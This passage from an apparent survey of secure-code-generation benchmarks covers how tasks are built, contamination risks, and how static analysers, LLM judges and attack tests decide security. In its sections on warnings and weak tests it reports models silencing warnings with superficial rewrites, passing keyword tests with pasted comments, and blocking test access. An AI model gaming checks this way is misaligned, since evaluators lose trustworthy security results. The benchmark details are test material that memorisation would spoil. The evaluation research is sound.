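Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) wrote larger tasks for *BAXBENCH*. In each task, the model builds the complete backend of a small web application, the part that runs on the server and answers requests. Pairing 28 applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart, with 14 web frameworks in six languages gives 392 tasks. The tests send requests to the running application and don't inspect its code, so the same tests work for all 14 frameworks.

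CWEval builds each task around a weakness, whereas Vero and colleagues started with ordinary applications and then looked for what could go wrong. One application is a calculator that receives an expression such as `3 + 4 - 2` as text. The quickest solution in many languages is to pass the text to a function called `eval`, which runs it as a program, but this lets a visitor send a program instead of a sum. Security experts wrote attacks for each application from a list of suspected weaknesses, which they extended after examining solutions by people and by GPT-4o. The attacks on each application cover 3.3 weakness types on average. The best model in the original evaluation, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a joint pass rate of 37%.

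These tasks are closer to real work than single functions, but the applications are small, with one to five endpoints each. The model also writes them from scratch, so it never has to fit its code into an existing project. The 392 tasks are built from only 28 application ideas.

Vero and colleagues concede that they can't fully prevent contamination of a public benchmark, but argue that accidental contamination is unlikely because they publish no reference solutions. Without these, a model can't copy an official answer. But the attacks are part of the public code, and training a model on them shows it what to defend against. Other people may also post solutions.

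### Seeds multiplied by a language model

Writing tasks by hand is slow, so for SeCodePLT, Nie and colleagues carefully made a smaller number of tasks, called seeds, and had a language model vary them. The Python seeds are hand-written. The C and C++ seeds come from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and the Java seeds come from Juliet, a public set of test programs. Juliet labels its vulnerable and repaired functions "bad" and "good", so Nie and colleagues had to replace such names with random strings and remove all the comments.

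GPT-4o then rewrites each task description in three ways, and a second step produces three variants of the code for each rewrite. These variants only rename variables and functions and reorder instructions whose order doesn't matter. Each seed yields up to ten samples, including the seed itself. The pipeline runs the vulnerable and patched versions of every sample and keeps the sample only if both versions work and only the patched one passes the security tests. It also rejects samples whose wording is too close to the seed. The resulting benchmark has more than 5,900 samples covering 44 weakness types, and people have checked about 1,600 of the samples.

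*SECODEPLT* says that mutation creates unseen samples and so ensures that a model cannot rely on memorisation. The abstract of the published version weakens this claim by stating that each mutated sample "retains the seed's security semantics". One seed, for example, comes from a decoder for Nikon camera images. The vulnerable code checks that the image isn't empty or too large, but not that its width is even, which the decompression step requires. A variant may rename the width variable and reword the task, but the missing check is the same. As with the renamed variables in SecRepoBench, a model that remembers the idea of the fix can still apply it.

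Generating variants from a seed also makes the benchmark look larger than it is. Ten variants of one seed test the same piece of security knowledge, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate vulnerabilities would.

The seeds also differ in realism. The models Nie and colleagues tested did better in Python than in C and C++, where even the two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, failed the functional tests more than half the time. Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to the seeds, since the C and C++ code comes from real projects and is more complex than code written for a benchmark. The languages differ too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

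### Tasks that models write from scratch

A language model can also write tasks from scratch. AutoBaxBuilder (von Arx and colleagues, 2026) generates both secure-coding tasks and their security tests this way. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as having 40 tasks, 11 weakness types and a way to control difficulty. A newly written task has no earlier fix that a model could have memorized. It may still be less novel than it looks, because the model that writes it draws on its training data, which probably shares much of its code with other models' training data.

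Luo and colleagues' own system makes tasks on demand for a chosen weakness. The tasks test whether an agent can find and repair vulnerabilities, so they don't measure secure code generation directly, but the same method could make tasks that do. One agent researches the weakness, others plan the program and the attacks, and another builds the project with the vulnerabilities in it. A reviewer agent checks the result, and an automatic validator makes the final decision. Among other requirements, the reference solution must get full marks and the vulnerable project must still pass its functional tests.

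The system decides what to make next with a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each agent *j* an ability θ and each task *i* a difficulty β and a discrimination α, which is how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones:

$$\Pr(\text{agent } j \text{ solves task } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of solving it, and the result is most informative. A task that every agent solves provides almost no information about which agent is better. The system looks for ability levels with many agents but few informative tasks, then selects or generates tasks of that difficulty. It needed 244 tasks to reach a set level of precision, compared with 346 when Luo and colleagues generated tasks without this feedback.

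The final set has 353 tasks covering 151 weakness types in six languages. Experts rated the projects 4.1 out of 5 for realism, the lowest of their six ratings. The projects are small, with a median of 1,009 lines of code, far fewer than the SusVibes projects have. An agent can read a project of that size in full, so these tasks leave out much of the difficulty of working in a large project.

All the agents that generated tasks ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the test and came second to GLM-5.3, whose best pass rate was 28.3%. This gives no clear sign that a model does better on tasks generated by a model from its own family, though a small advantage could easily go unnoticed in a single ranking.

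### Private company code

Some tasks come from a company's internal vulnerabilities, which are real and whose fixes are not in any public history. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that all 98 of the benchmark's cases derive from vulnerabilities in the internal code of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company where most of the team works. Security experts collected the vulnerabilities, removed or disguised anything sensitive, and reduced each to a task about a single function. They then built a new project around it that would run, so most of the code surrounding the real flaw is a reconstruction.

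One case is a Go function that pings another computer several times and returns the average delay. The vulnerable version puts the computer's name between quotation marks in a shell command. An attacker can supply a name containing a quotation mark, which ends the quoted part early, and then add a second command. LSCBench's `mount` task has nearly the same flaw, and the same fix works for both. A model may well know this fix from public code, but that isn't contamination, because the benchmark should measure the ability to apply a general rule to a new program.

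Chen and colleagues say that the internal origin reduces the risk of contamination. It did so only until publication, because the benchmark and its tests are now on GitHub, where future models can train on them. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, so its private code may be available for training them. There is no evidence that Alibaba trained Qwen on these cases, but outsiders cannot check.

The 35 Java scenarios in LSCBench, which also come from company code, have no public CVE or fix. However, nobody outside the company can compare a scenario with the original to judge how much has changed.

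### New flaws in real projects, and withheld tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) built *CWE-bench* from real projects because they consider code generated by language models too unlike real software. To make the answers new, they inject new vulnerabilities into open-source projects that once had a CVE, then write attacks that exploit the injected flaws. The benchmark has 250 tasks for 185 weakness types in eight languages. The tasks involve auditing and repair, not code generation. The agent receives the vulnerable project and a description of who might attack it, and has to find and fix the flaws without knowing what or where they are. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, succeeded in 67% of attempts.

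Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also checked that the developers' published fix for the old CVE does not pass, so an agent can't succeed just by recalling that fix. An agent that remembers the rest of the project might still succeed, because an injected flaw is a change to public code, and the agent could recognise the change and reverse it.

Of the benchmark's 250 tasks, 100 are public, with reference patches and records of the agents' attempts, and 150 are withheld. The eleven agents had similar results on both sets. Their success rates differed by 2.7 percentage points on average, and their rankings were close (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the withheld ones. The largest differences were for Hy4 Preview, which scored 7.8 points higher on the public set, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 6.3 points lower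 on it. With sets of 100 and 150 tasks, chance could produce differences of this size.

The public tasks were new at the time of the comparison, so the models had presumably seen neither the public nor the withheld tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that publishing tasks is harmless. The figures are useful mainly as a baseline. If later models do much better on the public tasks than on the withheld ones, contamination will be the likely reason.

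Withholding tasks prevents outsiders from checking whether a test rejects correct repairs or a label is wrong. Such errors are common enough that SusVibes had to rewrite or drop tasks after its first release. Anyone can inspect the 100 public tasks to judge how carefully they were made, but that judgment applies to the other 150 only if the two sets are alike. The similar scores on the two sets suggest that they are similar in difficulty, at least.

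Withheld tasks are not completely secret either. To test a commercial model, the benchmark maker has to send the project and the instructions, though not the reference patch, to the company that runs the model, and trust the company not to keep or use them. The risk grows each time the maker tests another model.

### Choosing between two versions

TOSSS needs no tests because the model picks between the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. Damie and colleagues took 500 pairs in C and C++ and 500 in Java from MegaVul, a collection of about 17,000 vulnerable functions with their fixes. Across 14 models, the share of correct picks ranged from 0.48 for Mistral Large 2512, no better than guessing, to 0.89 for Kimi K2.5 when the prompt asked for the more secure version. Asking for security raised the average score by only two or three percentage points.

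The method takes few resources and can cover vulnerabilities that are hard to test for. Damie and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model that can't recognise secure code is unlikely to write it. If they are right, a model with a low score probably writes insecure code, though a high score is only weak evidence that a model writes secure code. The difference between two versions can also be easy to spot. The MiniUPnP fix, for example, only adds a condition, so a model could choose the secure version just by preferring code with more checks.

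The answers are public, since anyone can find both the vulnerable code and its fix, and the CVE entry and the project's history show which came later. The fixed version is also in every later copy of the project, so a model may favor it only because it appears more often in the training data. Damie and colleagues point out that model developers train on large amounts of public data that may overlap with benchmarks.

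### Replacing tasks as they age

If every published task eventually ends up in training data, benchmark makers can keep adding new ones. Damie and colleagues designed TOSSS to be extended this way. MegaVul's pipeline can collect newly published CVEs automatically, and each fix yields a new pair for TOSSS. A fix that became public after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data. But models have different cutoffs, so a set collected after one model's cutoff may predate another's, and scores on different sets are hard to compare.

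New tasks are also much harder to obtain when the agent has to write code that runs. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) is a repair benchmark for multi-party computation, a type of cryptography that lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Zhang and colleagues collected 7,305 proposed changes from five projects. An AI agent, with people reviewing the doubtful cases, found that 1,175 concerned the cryptography itself. Many of these had no usable tests or problem description, so a human expert and another agent wrote them. The final benchmark has 205 tasks, but it would have had 42 if Zhang and colleagues had accepted only changes that already came with suitable tests.

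A pipeline like this can run again on newer commits, but each run would find few tasks. If all the changes collected from five projects yield 205 tasks, the changes from the few months since a recent training cutoff might yield only a handful. The benchmark's maker can draw on more projects or wait for more fixes, but the longer the wait, the more of those fixes will be in the next models' training data.

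## How does a benchmark decide that code is secure?

A benchmark can judge a program's security in three ways. A static analyser can search the source code for risky patterns, a language model can read the code and give a verdict, or a test can attack the running program and check what happens. All three sometimes reject secure code and sometimes miss vulnerabilities. Early benchmarks relied mainly on static analysis. Newer ones mostly run attacks, though several combine methods, as this table shows. It draws partly on a comparison by Wu and colleagues.

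| Benchmark | How it judges security |
|---|---|
| *Asleep at the Keyboard* | Static analysis and human inspection |
| A.S.E | Static analysis, with rules for each CVE |
| SeCodePLT | Tests, plus a language model for some weakness types |
| SecureVibeBench | Proof of concept and static analysis |
| SecRepoBench | The input that originally caused a crash |
| CWEval, BaxBench, SusVibes, LSCBench | Tests |

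### Static analysers

Static analysers such as CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit run quickly and take little compute. They check a program's code against a list of rules. Each rule describes how people usually write a certain flaw, so it can miss the same flaw written in an unusual way.

Peng and colleagues demonstrate this with a task from SecurityEval, an older benchmark that used CodeQL as its judge. The task concerns a website that may redirect visitors only to its own addresses. The relevant CodeQL rule looks for a web address that appears as fixed text in certain kinds of comparison. All four of these checks are insecure, but the rule catches only two:

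| Check on the visitor's address | An attacker's address that passes | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Host name contains `.example.com` | `a.example.com.attack.com` | warns |
| Host name ends in `example.com` | `attack-example.com` | warns |
| Host name contains the variable `DOMAIN`, set to `example.com` | `a.example.com.attack.com` | silent |
| Whole address, split at the dots, has `example` and `com` as its last two parts | `attack.com/#a.example.com` | silent |

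The third check works almost exactly like the first, but it keeps the text in a variable, and the rule no longer matches.

Peng and colleagues add a fifth version as an example of secure code that CodeQL wrongly flags, but the warning is correct. The code checks that the last two parts of the host name end in `example.com`. `attack-example.com` has only two parts and ends that way, so it gets through. CWEval's security tests for its own version of the task include that address and would have exposed the mistake.

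Semgrep raises a false alarm on BaxBench applications. These run in containers, and the specification requires them to accept connections on every network address (written `0.0.0.0`) so that the tests can reach them. Semgrep has a rule against this setting, which can expose a server to outsiders, and the rule matches even when the task requires the setting.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how often such errors occur. They had three models write Python programs for three benchmarks, then compared warnings from Semgrep and Bandit with each benchmark's own security verdict. These are the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models:

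| Benchmark | Working programs that are insecure | Insecure programs with a warning | Programs with a warning that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

Many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the code, so the analysers miss nearly all of them. On BaxBench, programs with a warning are no more likely to be insecure than working programs in general. RiskyPy was built from tasks whose solutions trigger warnings, and the analysers catch most of the insecure programs there. But they also flag most of the secure ones, so a warning is weak evidence that a program is insecure.

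*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) used human verdicts as the standard instead. Reviewers checked 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each aimed at one weakness type, and found that 61% were free of the targeted weakness. Semgrep passed a similar share, 60%, but its verdicts matched the reviewers' on only 65% of the programs.

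CodeQL passed 80% of the programs and agreed with the reviewers on 61%, the same as a tool that approved everything. (The study's other figures for CodeQL imply about 67%, so the 61% may be slightly too low.) CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep caught 54%. Counting only programs that both tools flagged raised the share of correct warnings to 76% but caught just 30% of the vulnerable programs. A benchmark with errors like these could still estimate the overall share of insecure code fairly well, but its ranking of models would be less trustworthy, because one model's coding style may suit the tools' rules better than another's.

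The problem gets worse if a model sees the warnings and tries to remove them. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that a superficial rewrite can silence a warning without fixing the flaw. Results from Lunghi and colleagues are consistent with this. When they passed Semgrep's warnings to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as it wrote RiskyPy programs, the share that worked and had no warnings rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, while the share that worked and that a separate judge considered safe rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Some of the removed warnings were probably false alarms, so hidden flaws don't account for all of the difference.

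#### Rules written for one vulnerability

Lian and colleagues agree that general-purpose rules are unreliable, so for A.S.E they wrote rules for each CVE. A rule traces untrusted input from where it enters the affected project to where it can do harm, and experts confirm that the rule detects the original vulnerability. Lian and colleagues prefer this to tests because they think tests general enough for many languages and frameworks, like BaxBench's, overlook vulnerabilities.

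Tailored rules should raise fewer false alarms, but they may still miss a new version of the same flaw, since the experts calibrated them on the original code. A.S.E's scoring is also lenient, because it counts a solution as secure if it reduces the number of warnings, even if some remain. The benchmark checks that the code fits into the project and has valid syntax, but it doesn't run functional tests. The overall score is a weighted average of security (60%), quality (30%) and stability (10%). Quality is the share of solutions that pass those basic checks, and stability measures how consistent the results are over three runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.7 for security, 91.6 for quality and 75.0 for stability, which gives 63.0. This matches the main results table, so the 52.79 in the paper's introduction appears to be an error.

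#### CWEval against the older method

Peng and colleagues compared earlier evaluations based on static analysis with their own tests. They checked CyberSecEval, an older benchmark built from vulnerable code in open-source projects. Its static analyser had originally flagged all 1,916 samples. When they reran the analyser on the samples as published, it flagged only 562, or 29%. The samples are fragments with syntax errors and missing libraries, which the analyser can't process properly.

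The second comparison concerns SafeCoder, a method of training models to write safer code. Its developers had measured security on one set of tasks and function on another, and found that the trained model wrote much safer code and was just as capable. On CWEval, which tests both on the same tasks, the picture was different:

| CodeLlama 7B, one attempt | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
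| Original model | 30.8% | 13.8% |
| After SafeCoder training | 15.4% | 7.4% |

Training halved both rates. The share of working solutions that were secure hardly changed, from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code. Older evaluations could miss this, because ordinary functional benchmarks consist mostly of algorithm puzzles and static analysers don't flag code that does nothing. But the comparison changes both the tasks and how the code is judged, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to static analysis.

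### Language models as judges

A language model can take a program's purpose into account. Given the BaxBench specification, it could infer that the application has to accept outside connections. It can also look for flaws that have no fixed pattern, such as a missing permission check. But it doesn't run the code, so it has to predict what the code would do.

Suppose the archive importer works out where each file would be written and accepts any path that starts with `/srv/imports`. A judge might well approve this check, even though it lets a file called `../imports-old/settings.conf` be written to `/srv/imports-old`, a different folder whose path starts with the same characters. A judge that reads only the importer may also report a vulnerability that no attacker can use, if another source file already rejects dangerous names.

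The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* reports that verdicts vary widely with the prompt and the surrounding context. Lian and colleagues list the model version and random variation as further causes, and object that such results are hard to reproduce.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) applied all three methods in sequence to 1,355 Python programs from collections of security-sensitive code. Bandit and Semgrep found nothing wrong with 654 of them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, then examined each of these five times and flagged at least one suspected vulnerability in most runs for 235 of them. Finally, an agent using the same model wrote and ran attacks, fully or partly confirming a vulnerability in 95 programs, or 14.5% of the 654. Frequent examples were predictable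 random numbers where unpredictable ones are needed, and password hashes that are too quick to compute.

That leaves 140 suspected programs unconfirmed. Some were presumably false alarms, but in others the agent may have failed to write a working attack. The 14.5% is therefore not a full count of what the static analysers missed, especially as nobody attacked the programs the language model cleared. The confirmed cases also depend on one model's judgement at both stages.

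Human experts don't always provide a firm standard either. Lunghi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge security on RiskyPy, because it would have been circular to use the same analysers that had guided the code generation. To check the model's judgements, they had two software engineers independently label 50 of the programs. The engineers agreed on only 33 (66%), with one labelling 30 programs secure and the other labelling 17 secure. The model agreed with them on 74% and 72% of the programs, so it was closer to each engineer than they were to each other. It also matched them on 28 of the 33 programs where they agreed. This supports using the model as a substitute for one expert, but it doesn't show that any of the three was right about the disputed programs.

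### Tests that attack the program

A test avoids much of this guesswork by running the program and checking the outcome. CWEval's tests check for different outcomes depending on the weakness. They set a time limit to catch flaws that let attackers freeze a program, use a tool to detect memory errors in C, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, and check whether a SQL injection attack altered the data.

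One LSCBench task is an import service for configuration files in YAML, a text format. With the parser's default settings, a YAML file can make the program create almost any kind of object, including one that writes to the disk. The security tests upload files designed to create a marker file on the server, then check whether it exists. A solution passes these tests if the marker file never appears, regardless of how it prevents this.

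The makers of CWEval, SusVibes and LSCBench also check their tests against code that they know to be secure or vulnerable.

An attack can still fail on vulnerable code because it cannot reach the application. When Lunghi and colleagues showed models the Semgrep warning about `0.0.0.0`, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Neither the tests nor the attacks could then reach the application. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the attacks broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the joint pass rate fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. As a further safeguard, LSCBench requires its functional and security tests to enter the program by the same route, so an agent that closes the route to attackers also fails the functional tests.

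### Tests that a comment can pass

Some automated tests never attempt an attack. Wu and colleagues found many such tests in CVE-Factory, the collection that supplied most of LSCBench's vulnerabilities. These tests search the repaired file for a keyword or an error message, or check that a package's name appears in a list, and some never load the project. They check that the text of the developers' fix is present without testing whether the fix works. An agent could therefore pass by adding a comment with the expected words while leaving the vulnerability in place.

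Wu and colleagues had a coding agent write new tests for all 226 selected CVEs, requiring every attack to enter the way a real one would. Security experts then reviewed the tests that distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code, and broadened attacks that were too narrow.

The pasted-comment control checks for the original fault directly. Wu and colleagues take the vulnerable code and paste in every line of the developers' fix as a comment. The program behaves as before, but its text now contains the whole fix, so a sound security test must still fail the program. One of the inherited test suites, which searched a web page for certain text, passed after a single comment line was added. The control can't detect a test whose attack is real but too weak, because the vulnerable program fails that test as it should.

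Similar shortcuts occur in other benchmarks. Wu and colleagues looked at a test in SALLM, an earlier Python benchmark, that concerns deleting protected files. The test checks for the expected error message but not whether the file still exists, so a program could delete the file, print the message and pass.

### Tests that reject secure code

Developers usually write a test to confirm their own fix and have no reason to allow for other solutions. Benchmarks that reuse these tests, such as SusVibes, can therefore reject valid solutions that differ from the developer's.

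*Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) gives an example from Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. One of its functions turns a list of names and values into HTML attributes. In older versions, a name could contain spaces, so an attacker could use a name such as `src=1 onerror=alert(1)` to add a second attribute that runs a script (CVE-2024-22195). The developers' fix rejects names with spaces, and their test expects an error containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, wrote a version that blocks the attack and rejects a wider range of dangerous characters, but it fails the test because its error message begins "Invalid character in attribute name".

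An agent can hardly guess the exact wording of an error message that the task never mentions. Compagna judged 21 of the 200 tasks in the first version of SusVibes infeasible for reasons like this and left them out of the scores. He still runs them, because passing one is a sign that the agent copied the developers' fix. Leaving them out changes the scores only modestly. The best joint pass rate at the League's launch was 17.3%, or 31 of 179 tasks, and would have been 15.5% of the full 200. Strict tests therefore explain only a small part of the gap between working and secure code, unless many more of them remain undetected.

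A test can be too specific about function calls as well as error messages. Wu and colleagues describe a SusVibes test for Django that checks whether the program calls a particular protective function. A solution that achieves the same protection another way could fail it.

Even a sound test can lead to a wrong score if the evaluator counts the results badly. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports an example in a task from the image library Pillow. The scoring allowed three failed tests for this task, since some tests in an old project fail whatever the agent does. One solution failed only two tests and so counted as secure, but one of the two was `test_oom`, the task's only security test.

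Counting errors also denied credit to solutions that had passed their security tests. Compagna changed the scoring to check each relevant security test's result by name. After that change and a stricter search for copied solutions, the score for GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 17.3% to 21.8%. Finding more copied solutions would only have lowered the score, so the rise presumably comes from the corrected counting. The increase is eight tasks, which is large for an agent that previously had 31 secure solutions.

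### What one proof of concept leaves open

Many security tests replay a single proof of concept, often the one from the original vulnerability report. A program can block that input and still be vulnerable to a slightly different one. For example, the importer that accepts any path starting with `/srv/imports` would block `../settings.conf` and pass a test that tried nothing else. LSCBench reduces this risk by using several attacks, with an average of 6.8 security tests per scenario.

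Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much a proof of concept can overlook. Their study concerns repair, so the agent receives a description of the bug and knows that it has to fix something. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and tested each repair in four phases:

1. The project must still build.
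2. The proof of concept must not trigger the vulnerability in any of ten runs. The repetition matters because some bugs appear only occasionally.
3. The project's existing tests must pass.
4. The tests that the developers added with their own fix must pass as well.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows why the fourth phase matters. PHP's `range()` function produces a series of values between two endpoints. The faulty code checked whether both endpoints were text by adding up the internal numbers that PHP uses for their types. A decimal number and an empty list happened to give the same total as two pieces of text, so `range(9.9, [])` made the program treat a number as text and crash.

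Le and colleagues compare two repairs. The developers' repair replaces the sum with a direct check of the types, while the other reports an error unless both endpoints are text. Both stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the second also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number, and only the developers' new test detects this.

Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs, without showing them the proof of concept:

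| Model | Proof of concept | Existing tests | Developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 produced 101 repairs that stopped the proof of concept, but 33 of them failed the developers' tests. If the proof of concept were the only check, the model would have nearly solved the benchmark. Nearly every repair passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to separate good repairs from bad ones.

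Le and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that models have become good at suppressing symptoms. That is probably true of some of the 33 repairs, but a repair can fail the developers' test for other reasons. The second `range()` repair closed the vulnerability but broke a feature, and the Jinja solution closed the vulnerability and failed only because of the wording of its error message. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some developers' tests may be too narrow. The pass rates don't distinguish between these causes, so the 33 failures can't all be counted as open vulnerabilities.

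A fault in the evaluation can also cause a correct repair to be marked as a failure. In one case, from the Go web framework Fiber, the agent fixed the bug correctly and then improved the project's tests, as instructed. It had changed the file where the developers' new test belonged, so the evaluation software couldn't insert that test and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues found that such collisions can affect up to about 32% of cases in a run. Their software now restores the original test files before adding the new tests.

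In secure code generation, the agent writes a feature without being told about any bug, so these pass rates don't apply, but the benchmarks use the same two kinds of test. SecRepoBench and SecureVibeBench rely on a proof of concept, so they are more likely to accept a solution that blocks only the known attack. SusVibes uses developers' tests and is more likely to reject a secure solution that differs from the original. All three benchmarks also have separate functional tests, which can catch a defence that breaks the feature, but only if they cover the affected behaviour.

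### Variation between runs

Coding agents don't give the same answer every time, so a score also depends partly on luck. To measure this, Compagna ran one agent ten times on 20 SusVibes tasks that he chose to cover a range of difficulty. The joint pass rate ranged from 25% to 35% (five to seven tasks), with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. The functional pass rate ranged from 85% to 100%.

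Six borderline tasks produced all of the variation. Three tasks that looked unsolvable after a single run passed 53% of the time on average, and two that counted as securely solved passed the security tests in only 60% of runs, so one run is weak evidence about any individual task.

Compagna recommends allowing for an uncertainty of at least two to three points in a League score. The League uses 179 tasks, and random differences partly cancel out over a larger set. If the full set has the same proportion of borderline tasks and they vary independently, the standard deviation should be about

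$$3.4 \times \sqrt{20/179} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

and two standard deviations come to a little over two points, which fits his recommendation. This covers only repeated runs on the same tasks. A different selection of 179 tasks would give a different score even if the agent never varied. For a joint pass rate near 17%, that adds a standard error of about 2.8 points, which matters to anyone who wants to generalise beyond this particular set.

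### What a "secure" verdict means

A "secure" verdict means only that the attacks in the tests did not expose the weakness being tested. The importer, for example, might keep every file inside its folder and still let a small archive expand until it fills the disk. Firouzi and Ghafari caution that their human labels have the same limit, because a program without the target weakness may have others.

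People can answer the narrow question consistently. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each program and agreed almost completely, with a kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), although some discussion between them may have contributed to this. The two engineers in Lunghi and colleagues' study looked for any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, and their kappa was 0.36. The studies also used different programs and reviewers, so the difference in questions may not explain the whole gap.

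A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that the program resists that attack. If a benchmark's tests are sound, the joint pass rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of tasks for which the agent wrote working code with no vulnerabilities. Tests that reject secure code, like the one for Jinja, make this limit less reliable because they lower the score.

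## Which weaknesses do the benchmarks cover, and how is coverage assessed?

Each security test looks for one kind of weakness, so a benchmark's score applies only to the weaknesses in its tasks. Benchmark makers describe this coverage by counting the CWEs in their tasks, by calculating how much of a ranked list of weaknesses the tasks include, or by sorting the tasks into the ten risk categories of OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. These measures often give different results, and none of them shows how many tasks cover each type of weakness.

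### How the CWE list is organised

MITRE arranges the CWE list as a hierarchy of pillars, classes, bases and variants, from broadest to narrowest. The document importer's flaw falls under a pillar for failing to control a resource properly (CWE-664). Below that is a class for names that lead to the wrong resource (CWE-706), and then path traversal (CWE-22), which is a base. The children of path traversal include relative path traversal (CWE-23), which has a child for paths containing `\..\` (CWE-29). An entry can have more than one parent.

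A count of CWEs is hard to interpret because a benchmark can count an entry and its descendants separately. The SusVibes list in Zhao and colleagues includes CWE-22, CWE-23 and CWE-29 as three types. All 18 path traversal scenarios in LSCBench are labelled CWE-22, so they count as one type.

Even benchmarks with many weakness types cover a small part of the list. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count 956 active weaknesses in the October 2026 version. The 79 types in SusVibes are about 8% of these, and the 24 in LSCBench are 2.5%.

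### MITRE's ranked lists

A ranked list separates common and serious weaknesses from obscure ones. For its 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous, MITRE analysed 39,080 CVEs from June 2024 to June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the score for a weakness *X* as

$$\text{Score}(X) = 100 \times \frac{n_X - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}} \times \frac{s_X - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

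where *n* is the number of CVEs that the weakness caused and *s* is their average severity on a standard ten-point scale. Suppose the rarest weakness caused 1 CVE and the commonest 5,001, and average severities run from 3 to 10. A weakness with 501 CVEs and an average severity of 6.5 would then score 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a devastating weakness that people rarely report still ranks low. The full ranking had 571 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025).

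A second list contains the ten weaknesses that do the most damage in real attacks. According to MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2025), this list uses the same method as the first, but only includes CVEs that also appear in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA records flaws that attackers have used.

The two lists differ considerably. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site request forgery third, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site, and missing authorization fourth. Neither had any CVEs in the KEV catalogue. OS command injection comes first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025) with 20 CVEs, and the fourth-ranked weakness has only 11. With numbers this small, the order could easily change from one year to the next.

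Both lists cover software in every language, so a single-language benchmark is at a disadvantage when its coverage is measured against them. For example, use after free, in which a program uses memory it has already released, is second on the KEV list but seldom arises in Python, which manages memory automatically.

A benchmark's coverage of the Top 25 can also change without any change to its tasks. Until 2025, MITRE converted all weakness labels to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses before ranking them. In 2025, it began using the labels as given, and more specific weaknesses moved up the list. Three of LSCBench's 24 weakness types (memory buffer bounds, integer overflow and resource consumption) were on the 2024 list but not the 2025 list.

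### OWASP's categories

The OWASP Top 10:2025 groups 248 CWEs into broader categories, such as broken access control, injection and cryptographic failures. For the Agent Security League, Compagna assigns a task to a category if the category includes the task's CWE or any of that CWE's ancestors in the CWE hierarchy. For example, CWE-29 falls under broken access control because that category includes its grandparent, CWE-22.

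A task can count in several categories, so the category totals can add up to more than the number of tasks. About 8% of SusVibes tasks have two CWE labels, but a task with only one label can also count in two categories. For example, OWASP maps failure to verify a digital signature (CWE-347) to cryptographic failures, but maps its parent, insufficient verification of data authenticity (CWE-345), to software and data integrity failures. Under Compagna's rule, a task labeled CWE-347 counts in both.

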